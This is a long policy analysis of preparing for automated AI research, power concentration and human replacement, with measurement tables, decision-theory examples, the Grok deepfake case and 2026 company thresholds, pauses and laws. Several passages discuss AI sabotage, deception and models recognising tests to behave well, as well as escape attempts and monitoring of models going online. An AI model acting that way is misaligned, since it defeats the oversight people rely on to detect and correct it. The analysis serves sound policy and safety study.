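Governments may therefore have to decide before they have good evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment chaired by Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures adopted early on weak evidence may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden gain in capability may leave them no time to prepare.

The dilemma is most severe for the acceleration of AI research, because serious consequences might come only months after clear evidence. Human replacement would probably take longer, but the longer people waited, the less power they would have to resist it, as employers and governments came to need them less.

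Better early evidence would make the choice easier, and companies could collect much of it now.

### What AI companies could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research. Some track how much of the work AI does, others how fast AI improves, and others whether people can still supervise the process. Chan and colleagues use "oversight gap" to mean the difference between the supervision the research needs and what it gets. The table lists all 14 measures and one way each could mislead.

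| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research | Whether AI could do the work | Tests are tidier than real research |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on which people and tasks the testers choose |
| Deliberate sabotage by a test system | How much of it the company's monitoring catches | An AI told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
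| Tests for deception and other misbehaviour | How much supervision a system needs | Models can recognise tests |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | The pace of software progress | The best possible score may not be rising |
| Staff surveys | Which teams AI helps most | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in major decisions | Who really steers the research | Staff may understate AI's influence |
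| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to checking AI | Time spent checking does not show how well they check |
| Defects in AI's work | Whether errors get past reviewers | Nobody counts the errors that nobody finds |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether AI acts against its operators in real work | Successful attempts may leave no trace |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | Staff numbers may rise until full automation |
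| How companies divide their computing power | A shift towards running AI researchers | More efficient models can do more work on the same chips |
| Computing's share of research spending | A shift from wages to machines | Chip prices and salaries also affect it |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much independence a company allows | Staff may not follow the written rules |

The measures are more useful in combination. For example, it would be worrying if AI took a larger part in major decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work. Comparing teams matters too, because faster progress would be more dangerous if AI sped up capabilities research much more than safety research.

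Anthropic and OpenAI already report several figures of this kind. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also don't say how much automation is too much. Without such a level, a company can carry on as before even if every figure rises.

### One number that nobody publishes

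Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for a long list of data, including how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The most revealing figure may be the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems that do research, but they found no data on it.

In one model, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises a company's total research effort by the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by γ (gamma). Gamma measures how much more each AI researcher contributes when the underlying AI model improves. Existing estimates imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3, so if a company spent 20% of its research budget on AI researchers, a one-point gain would raise research effort by 3% to 6%. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a rise of about 15% per point, so the company would have to spend half of its research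 budget on AI researchers if γ were 0.3, and all of it if γ were 0.15.

These numbers are rough because the estimate of γ is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models. They also don't fit well with the gain of 9% per point suggested by Anthropic's staff survey, which would require a share between 30% and 60%. Perhaps the staff overestimated how much AI helps them, or γ is higher than the old studies suggest, or companies already spend far more on AI researchers than outsiders think.

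OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown a hundredfold. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly matter, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would matter a great deal. Publishing the share itself would help to settle which is closer to the truth.

### Experiments on research itself

Because the historical data are poor, Ho and Whitfill propose running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, describe one that would test whether a shortage of computing power holds research back. A company would give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

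The managers' answers would probably not settle much. The next table shows how many times faster research would go if only labour increased. It uses the formula in which ρ describes how well labour can replace computing power, and it weights the two equally.

| ρ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |

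No manager could reliably tell a 40% gain from a 33% gain, yet the first is compatible with research 32 times as fast as today's, and the second with at most a doubling. A trial with a hundred times the labour would easily separate the two cases. A company can't hire a hundred times its staff for a month, but it may soon be able to run that many AI researchers. As long as the AI is good enough to stand in for people, a trial with AI labour would therefore be cheaper and more informative than one with human staff.

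### Indicators for the other two risks

Published work on the other two risks offers fewer ready-made measures, but it suggests what to look for. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has. The gaps between countries in both are worth tracking, with the gap in AI quality preferably measured in months, since a leader needs time to use its advantage. Kokotajlo predicts that leading companies will "go quiet", so another sign would be a company that keeps building data centres but stops releasing better models. It might be keeping its best systems for itself.

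Nuclear powers could also reveal their concerns through their behavior. A government that feared its submarines were vulnerable might send more of them to sea or build more mobile launchers, and satellites can observe some of this. These changes would be evidence of what the government believed, but it could be wrong.

The routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe require different indicators. Useful ones would be how many people can command a company's most capable system, who can see the instructions they give it, and how much of soldiers' and officials' work AI has taken over.

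The share of national income that goes to workers could give an earlier warning of human replacement than wages could. In the invented economy with nine machines per worker, the workers' share has already halved by the time wages peak. In the United States, where the share has long been stable at about 60%, a lasting fall to 50% would stand out. It would not prove that AI was responsible, because higher profits in industries with little competition could have the same effect.

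If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it would also help to track how much governments depend on people. One measure is the share of tax revenue that comes from workers. Another is whether an institution can still function with its AI switched off, which a ministry could test by working without it for a day. If the staff could no longer do the job, their legal right to overrule the AI would give them much less control.

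### How much a warning is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that one of these dangers is close, and an indicator gives a warning in 80% of cases where the danger is close and 30% of cases where it is not. Out of 1,000 cases, the danger is close in 100, and the indicator gives a warning in 80 of them. It also gives a false warning in 270 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 350 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the probability that the danger is close from 10% to about 23%. Without a warning, the probability falls to about 3%, because the danger is close in 20 of the 650 cases with no warning.

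A warning from this indicator would therefore more than double the probability, but the warning would still probably be false. A second warning from an independent indicator of the same quality would raise the probability to about 44%. The second warning would add less if both indicators had the same fault. For example, a model that can recognise one test may also recognise another.

The absence of a warning would be less reassuring if dangerous systems could hide their behaviour. Suppose they often recognised the test and behaved well, so the indicator gave a warning in only 30% of dangerous cases, the same rate as in harmless ones. The probability of danger would then stay at 10% whatever the result. If dangerous systems triggered a warning only 10% of the time, a clean result would raise the probability to 12.5%. To be reassured by a clean result, one needs some reason to think the model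 did not know about the test.

There are no past cases, so nobody can measure how often an indicator would give false warnings. But people can estimate that rate and write it down before they see the indicator's result, which makes the result harder to explain away.

### What would count against each risk

Even when nobody can observe a risk, specific claims about it can be refuted. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares offers no theory that data could prove wrong. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. They are still right that a prediction of disaster at an unspecified date can never be refuted.

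Self-sustaining acceleration would look much less likely if a hundredfold increase in capable AI labour barely sped up research on fixed hardware. It would also look less likely if AI came to lead nearly all of a company's research but the pace did not rise after allowing for higher spending. Neither result would rule out a slower acceleration in which revenue from AI pays for more chips.

A navy could test whether AI might allow a disarming attack, one route to a decisive strategic advantage, by using the best available AI to hunt its own submarines. If it kept failing to find them, one would seem less plausible. The public might never see the results, but the governments that fear such an attack would. Evidence about how long a lead in AI lasts would be easier to obtain. If rivals still caught up within weeks while the leader's research was going several times as fast as before, the leader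 would have little time to build anything decisive.

Comprehensive human replacement would become doubtful if employers were still paying people to do whole occupations a decade after AI could do them cheaply. Radiology can't test this yet, because AI can't do everything a radiologist does. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or ten years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, which counts against his timetable. The political half of the risk would look weaker if people in a heavily automated country voted to take decisions back from AI and the government obeyed.

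Sceptics should also have to name results that would change their minds. Someone who thinks AI will never keep speeding up its own development could agree to reconsider if a company's progress kept accelerating for two years while its staff, data and computing power stayed the same.

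## How preparing for a future risk differs from responding to a present harm

Societies mostly learn to control dangerous products by seeing what goes wrong. Victims complain, somebody measures the damage, and investigators work out who caused it. A court or regulator holds that person or company liable, lawmakers write a rule, and the producer corrects the product. These steps can overlap or change order, but they all respond to a harm that has already happened.

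### From the Grok images to an EU ban

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted millions of sexualised images on Musk's social network X between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. Users had found that it would "undress" real people in photographs. One victim was Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, whom Grok showed in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

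Because the images were public, outsiders could count them within weeks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images and classed 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised. That implies a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

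The larger figure of 3 million may include pictures of invented people, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, because the campaigners classified the images with an AI tool and did not look at users' requests. An AI-written entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), nevertheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual. People could still see that the harm was real and large without an exact count.

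The system that had made the images was easy to identify, but deciding who was legally responsible was harder. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it must first issue a provisional decision and let the company respond, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). The case was only reaching the decision phase in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

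The companies changed Grok much sooner. On 9 January, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, who could still use it for abuse. Five days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. It also promised to block requests to generate such images in countries where they are illegal, though Storey notes in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that users might get around the block by disguising their location.

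The European Union took until December to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Victims can complain to the authorities or go straight to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Mantzarlis found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that most of the biggest "nudifier" sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the regulators needed to enforce the AI Act fifteen months after the deadline.

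This response was slow and is still incomplete, but people could learn from its failures. It was clear within days that the first restriction on Grok was too weak, and X tried another. If the ban does not work, regulators can count the remaining sites and change how they enforce it.

### Where the cycle breaks down

An intelligence explosion has not happened yet, so there are no victims to complain, sue or testify before a parliamentary committee, and campaigners have no cases to sample. Nobody can know which company or government would cause one, and lawmakers have to guess what to forbid.

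The threat of liability can still deter companies in advance, but it works badly for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a risk that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $10 billion, but the company's own expected cost is only $100 million, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance could close some of the gap, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. After a coup or the conquest of the world, there might also be no independent court left to order payment.

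Correcting mistakes after they cause harm doesn't work when the harm happens only once and is irreversible. Present harms can be irreversible too. For example, a woman whose picture has spread across the internet can't get every copy back. But the people and institutions around her survive, and they can help her and protect future victims. If people permanently lost control over society, nobody would be able to act on what they had learned.

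The cycle would fail to different degrees for the three risks. It would fail almost completely for a decisive strategic advantage, because the first clear victims might be the governments responsible for responding. Comprehensive human replacement would begin with people losing particular jobs, and these people could be counted, compensated and heard at elections. The cycle would therefore work at first, but it might weaken as governments came to need those people less. A rapid acceleration of AI research would do harm only indirectly, through what people or AI systems did with the results.

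### The timing argument

Preparation must begin before the warning if it takes longer than the time between the warning and the event. A flood barrier takes years to build, but a storm forecast gives only a few days' notice, so cities don't wait for a forecast to start building.

The worked example from Chan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much time governments might have. In their model, progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after AI takes over all AI research. The governor of Illinois signed a law requiring independent audits of large AI developers on 6 July 2026, but the audit requirement takes effect almost 18 months later, on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A legislature that copied Illinois on the day AI research became fully automated would get its first audits after progress was already ten times as fast.

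The comparison is only illustrative. The 17 months come from one model with very uncertain inputs, and the model starts from full automation, which no company has reached. Useful warnings could appear long before then. Illinois chose the 18 months partly to let companies get ready, and governments in an emergency have passed and enforced laws within days. But the 18 months don't include the time it took to draft and pass the law, and the missing regulators in Austria, Belgium and Croatia show that governments can miss deadlines they set themselves.

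Governments might be able to use only part of the 17 months. In the same model, the pace of progress takes more than nine months to double, then less than eight more to reach ten times its original level. A doubling is hard to recognise even from inside a company, so a government that waited until it was unmistakable could lose more than half of that time.

Governments can prepare early without restricting AI early. Chan and colleagues want them to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. For example, a parliament could pass a law now that takes effect only if AI comes to lead a stated share of a company's research, and the government could train inspectors before they are needed.

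People can use the timing argument to work out when preparation for a danger must start, but not whether the danger is worth preparing for. The argument applies equally well to an asteroid or an alien invasion. To choose among possible disasters, people also need a way to weigh how likely and how bad each one is.

### Deciding without frequencies

The usual method is to calculate an expected value by multiplying each possible loss by its probability. Nobody can calculate the probability of an event that has never happened, but people can work out how likely the danger would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion loss. It breaks even if that chance is 0.2%, so someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support it. They would disagree about an equally effective measure that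 cost $500 billion, because it breaks even only at 10%.

A decision can also be valuable because it leaves other choices open, which economists call option value. In an invented example, a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would cost 1,000 units. A safeguard costing 60 would prevent the entire loss, but it can be installed in time after a warning only if somebody has already spent 5 on preparing it. The table gives the average cost of several policies. The imperfect indicator is the one from the earlier example, which gives a warning in 80% of dangerous cases and 30% of harmless ones.

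| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 |
| Install the safeguard now | 60 |
| Prepare now, and install it after a warning that is always right | 11 |
| Prepare now, and install it after a warning from the imperfect indicator | 46 |
| The same, but half of the correct warnings come too late | 86 |

If a good indicator can warn of the risk, preparing a safeguard and waiting costs much less than installing it immediately. Waiting is still worthwhile even if the indicator gives many false warnings. But if half of the correct warnings come too late, waiting costs more than installing the safeguard now. Much of the disagreement about when to regulate AI is therefore about how early and how reliable the warnings will be.

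Precaution gives extra weight to the worst outcome. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This modest principle removes one excuse for delay but does not set how much to spend. Stricter versions forbid anything that might lead to catastrophe, which is little help when every option might. For example, halting AI research could leave a country defenceless against a hostile government that continued its own, or without a drug it needed in the next pandemic.

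People who cannot agree on how likely a risk is may still agree on measures that are worth paying for whether or not the risk materialises. A tax office that can work for a week without its AI is better prepared for both gradual disempowerment and an ordinary software failure. Chan and colleagues recommend funding medical defences against biological threats created with AI, some of which would also help against natural epidemics. Such measures are a sensible place to start, but some dangers may require expensive measures that are useless if the danger never comes. A government that considered only measures with other benefits would never adopt them.

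### Tiny probabilities, early rules and the cost of delay

People can use expected value to justify any sacrifice if they imagine a large enough disaster. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, reducing its probability by one in a billion saves eight lives on average. If one also counts a quadrillion people who might live in the future, the same reduction is worth a million lives. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward later.

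One objection to acting on a tiny chance of catastrophe is that a costly measure might also have a tiny chance of causing one, so these probabilities can't settle whether to take the measure until there is evidence for one side. There is evidence that AI research could be automated, and few forecasters would call the chance tiny. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that automation would then lead to human extinction. The objection is therefore a weak argument against preparing for much faster AI progress, but a strong one against justifying an extreme measure only by the number of lives at stake.

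Early rules can also lock in wrong assumptions. In 1865, when powered road vehicles were heavy steam engines, Britain required a person to walk ahead of each one with a red flag. Parliament did not exempt light motor cars from such restrictions until 1896. AI rules could become outdated much faster. The Illinois law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth as many operations, and the law would not apply.

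This is a better argument for rules that regulators can update than for no rules. But the power to change rules can be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every AI company except its favourite. A measure against runaway progress would then help to concentrate power, one of the dangers it was supposed to reduce.

Delaying AI development could also cause deaths. If advanced AI led to treatments that saved a million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. Patients and their families would have a legitimate complaint, and nobody could prove to them that the delay had prevented a catastrophe. With a world population of 8 billion, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Some people will find that an easy choice, but others will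 refuse to let a million people die because of an estimate that no one can check. The objection applies mainly to pauses and limits on development, since recording accidents or securing a model's files delays medical research very little.

### Resilience or prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should focus on resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy. They therefore prefer measures that help whichever view of AI turns out to be right, such as stronger defences for important infrastructure, a healthy free press, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

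They also think that the main alternative, preventing the spread of powerful AI, could make the world more dangerous. It would mean allowing only a few companies to build such AI and watching everyone else closely. The controls would have to become more intrusive as computing became cheaper and knowledge spread, and one leak could defeat them. Hospitals, banks and ministries would depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all at once. Defenders would have fewer AI tools to choose from, and outsiders would have little means of resisting if the approved companies or their government tried to abuse their power.

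Resilience, in the sense of accepting the first harm and learning from it, is a reasonable policy only if people will be able to recover and use what they learned. A city can recover from a blackout because engineers survive, spare parts exist and other cities can send help. An AI system or a dictator that gained complete domination could prevent recovery. If people lost their influence because nobody needed them, they might lack the means to regain it.

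This reply is correct about what happens after an irreversible catastrophe, but resilience can also make one less likely. Nuclear submarines, for example, deter an attack because they can survive one. Similarly, well-protected computer systems would make it harder for an AI system to seize power, and officials who can still do their jobs without AI would be harder for a small group to replace.

Resilience therefore works best against harms that arrive in stages, including human replacement and many effects of faster AI progress. It works least well against a threat that spreads faster than people can repair the damage. With an engineered virus, for example, preventing the release matters more than resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against basing AI policy on prevention alone, but they do not show that a society can do without it.

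### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing. They pointed to exploited workers, the use of data without permission, synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and the concentration of power.

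Critics like Gebru and Bender argue that focusing on future AI risks draws attention and resources away from present harms. Journalists, legislators and funders have limited time and money, and a story about human extinction is more exciting than one about a faulty benefits system. The people whom AI harms today are often poor or belong to minorities, so they already have trouble getting attention. Talk of machines escaping control can also be good publicity, because it makes a company's product sound powerful, and it can shift responsibility from the people who build and sell a system to the system itself.

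*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), published in PNAS, tested part of this argument in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a cause of harm to society now, or as a source of benefits. They then said how concerned they were about different dangers.

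In a study, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants were much more concerned about the present harms in any case. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich statement that public debate should not be "either-or". The sample was large, and Hoes did not seem eager to defend warnings of catastrophe, which she called "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes that phrase with some annoyance, but accepts the finding as strong evidence that concern about one danger does not reduce concern about another.

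That is good evidence that distraction does not occur in public opinion, at least in the short term. However, reading a few headlines is not the same as hearing about extinction for years. Survey respondents can also say they are worried about everything without giving anything up. A foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both causes, and a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the others. The experiments did not measure how funders or lawmakers divide their money and time, so they cannot show whether warnings of catastrophe have changed budgets or laws.

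The laws of 2026 offer a little evidence on whether concern about future risks displaces work on present harms. The European Union agreed its ban on nudifiers in May, and Illinois adopted its law on catastrophic risks in July, so legislators in wealthy countries have not stopped dealing with present harms. But these were different legislatures, and nobody knows what either would have done if the debate had been different. A better test would compare research grants, committee hearings and regulators' staffing before and after the warnings of 2023. It would have to allow for new money, because a donor who funds work on extinction might otherwise have given nothing to research on discrimination.

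Campaigners worried about future AI may have reason to talk more about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for campaign organisations, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, warnings of extinction are too weak to draw the public away from other concerns, and people who want action on future risks would do better to start with harms that voters recognise.

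### Measures that serve both aims

Incident reports help with both present harms and future risks. A record of deepfakes, fraud and wrongful decisions helps regulators find victims and see which companies repeatedly cause harm. Reports of AI systems deceiving their operators or breaking out of a test could reveal a dangerous pattern before it causes a disaster. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason. Olson reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which are not known to have caused any harm.

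The two purposes need somewhat different records, though. A system based on news stories will catch incidents like the Grok images but miss an AI's failed escape attempt inside a company. According to Hunton, the Illinois law requires developers to report certain critical incidents within 72 hours, but it is aimed at catastrophic risks and would not help most victims of image abuse.

Computer security also helps with both present harms and future risks. A criminal who steals a model can remove its safeguards and use it for fraud, and a foreign government that steals the same model can erase a rival's lead. The defences that keep out human thieves would also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself elsewhere. Whistleblower protection helps employees report discriminatory products as well as secret attempts to automate research without supervision. Dealing with either kind of danger also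 requires appointing regulators who understand AI.

Other measures help only with present harms or only with future risks. A fast procedure for removing intimate images, refunds for fraud victims and most checks for bias in hiring software help people now, but they would do nothing to slow an intelligence explosion. A treaty to prevent a race for military AI, or an exercise in which ministers rehearse their response to an intelligence explosion, would do nothing for someone whose face is on a nudifier site today. When a government has to choose between such measures, the two causes do compete for money and staff, whatever the public thinks about either.

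## Preparations proposed and in place for each risk

By December 2026, AI companies had set thresholds for automated research and paused some of their training. Several legislatures had passed laws on advanced AI, and the United States and China had agreed to talk. Most of these measures concern self-improving AI, and companies can abandon many of them at any time.

### Company thresholds for automated research

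Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that sets how much AI-driven research should trigger extra safeguards. The table gives the thresholds from Anthropic's 2026 policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
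| Anthropic | AI research compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one | Assess the risk and add safeguards, with no promise to stop |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Protect the model better against theft |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
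| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress at about twice the 2020–2024 pace | Protect the model better, and review its safety before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stronger protection |

A company that doubled its pace of progress would reach Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's lower one, but it could still be far below OpenAI's Critical level. That level may also come too late as a warning. In an example from Chan and colleagues, progress becomes five times as fast about 15 months after full automation and ten times as fast about two months later. If OpenAI waited in that case for a fivefold pace to last several months, the pace would already have passed tenfold. The other half of OpenAI's definition, a superhuman AI research scientist, could give an earlier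 signal if the company recognised one.

Each company judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold. Anthropic clarified its own in version 3.1 of its policy, because readers could take it to mean a doubling of either overall AI progress or researchers' productivity. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic has also admitted that it did not always notice quickly when its development sped up, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach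 the AI self-improvement threshold*.

Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi lists the dropped pledge among critics' complaints, along with the lack of binding rules on internal deployment in a separate compliance document. The usual defence of such a change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead.

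Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to be ready for full automation. Anthropic does not currently expect that Claude could safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and is considering changing its policy to preserve human control. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

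### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might be extremely good at hacking. It also held back its largest planned training run and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. In September, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

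On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. It now trains models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role in the July attack a week after the attack ended.

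According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, such monitoring needs about 20% more computing power. A competitor that skipped it could therefore run six experiments for every five of OpenAI's on the same chips.

Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says no incident prompted it. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Finding that many issues shows why the time was useful, though the total doesn't indicate how many were serious.

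These pauses show that leading companies can stop some of their most valuable work. But each company chose what to stop, when to stop and when to start again. OpenAI says such decisions put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes them without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

### Proposals to set the pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in September 2026. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

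In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the speed of self-improvement and the general pace of frontier AI. The authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

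Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A waiting period sets a minimum time between model generations. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait up to four. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, nine doublings of software quality take about 17 months. If each doubling required a new model and research stopped during every wait, 14-day waits would stretch this to about 21 months and 90-day waits to about 44. The real delay would be shorter, because older models would continue the research during each wait. A company could also try to avoid the waits by splitting a large improvement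 into many small ones and claiming that none was significant.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed its own "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

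OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much better at research without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

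Some critics suspect that established companies want rules that keep competitors out. Others doubt that automated research is dangerous. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Mark Riedl accuses the big companies of joining a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa sees no real cause for concern. The companies' commercial motives are a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but they are weak evidence about whether automated research is dangerous.

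### What Chan and colleagues want governments to do

Chan and colleagues prioritize finding out how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer and slow it, and preparing society for the consequences.

One proposal is for AI companies to fill the gaps in current reporting on internal deployment by sending standard reports to governments and auditors. Independent evaluators could test a model before its developer used it internally, or work permanently inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. The strictest duties would fall on companies whose AI was among the most capable at research or above a threshold set by governments.

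A government could slow research by allowing further development only with adequate monitoring, or by limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It could also arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research jobs without switching off everything else, and require some tests to run on computers with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues also suggest subsidies and computing power for safety research, which would change the direction of progress as well as its speed.

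To help society adapt, governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They would also learn to use AI safely in their own work so they could respond faster. These proposals are not binding until governments adopt them.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse its power by slowing every company except a favourite. This would be harder if the rules applied equally to all large developers and developers could appeal to the courts. But appeals take time, and a government might have only months to act.

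### The laws and the White House accord

| Measure | Who must act | Main duties | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
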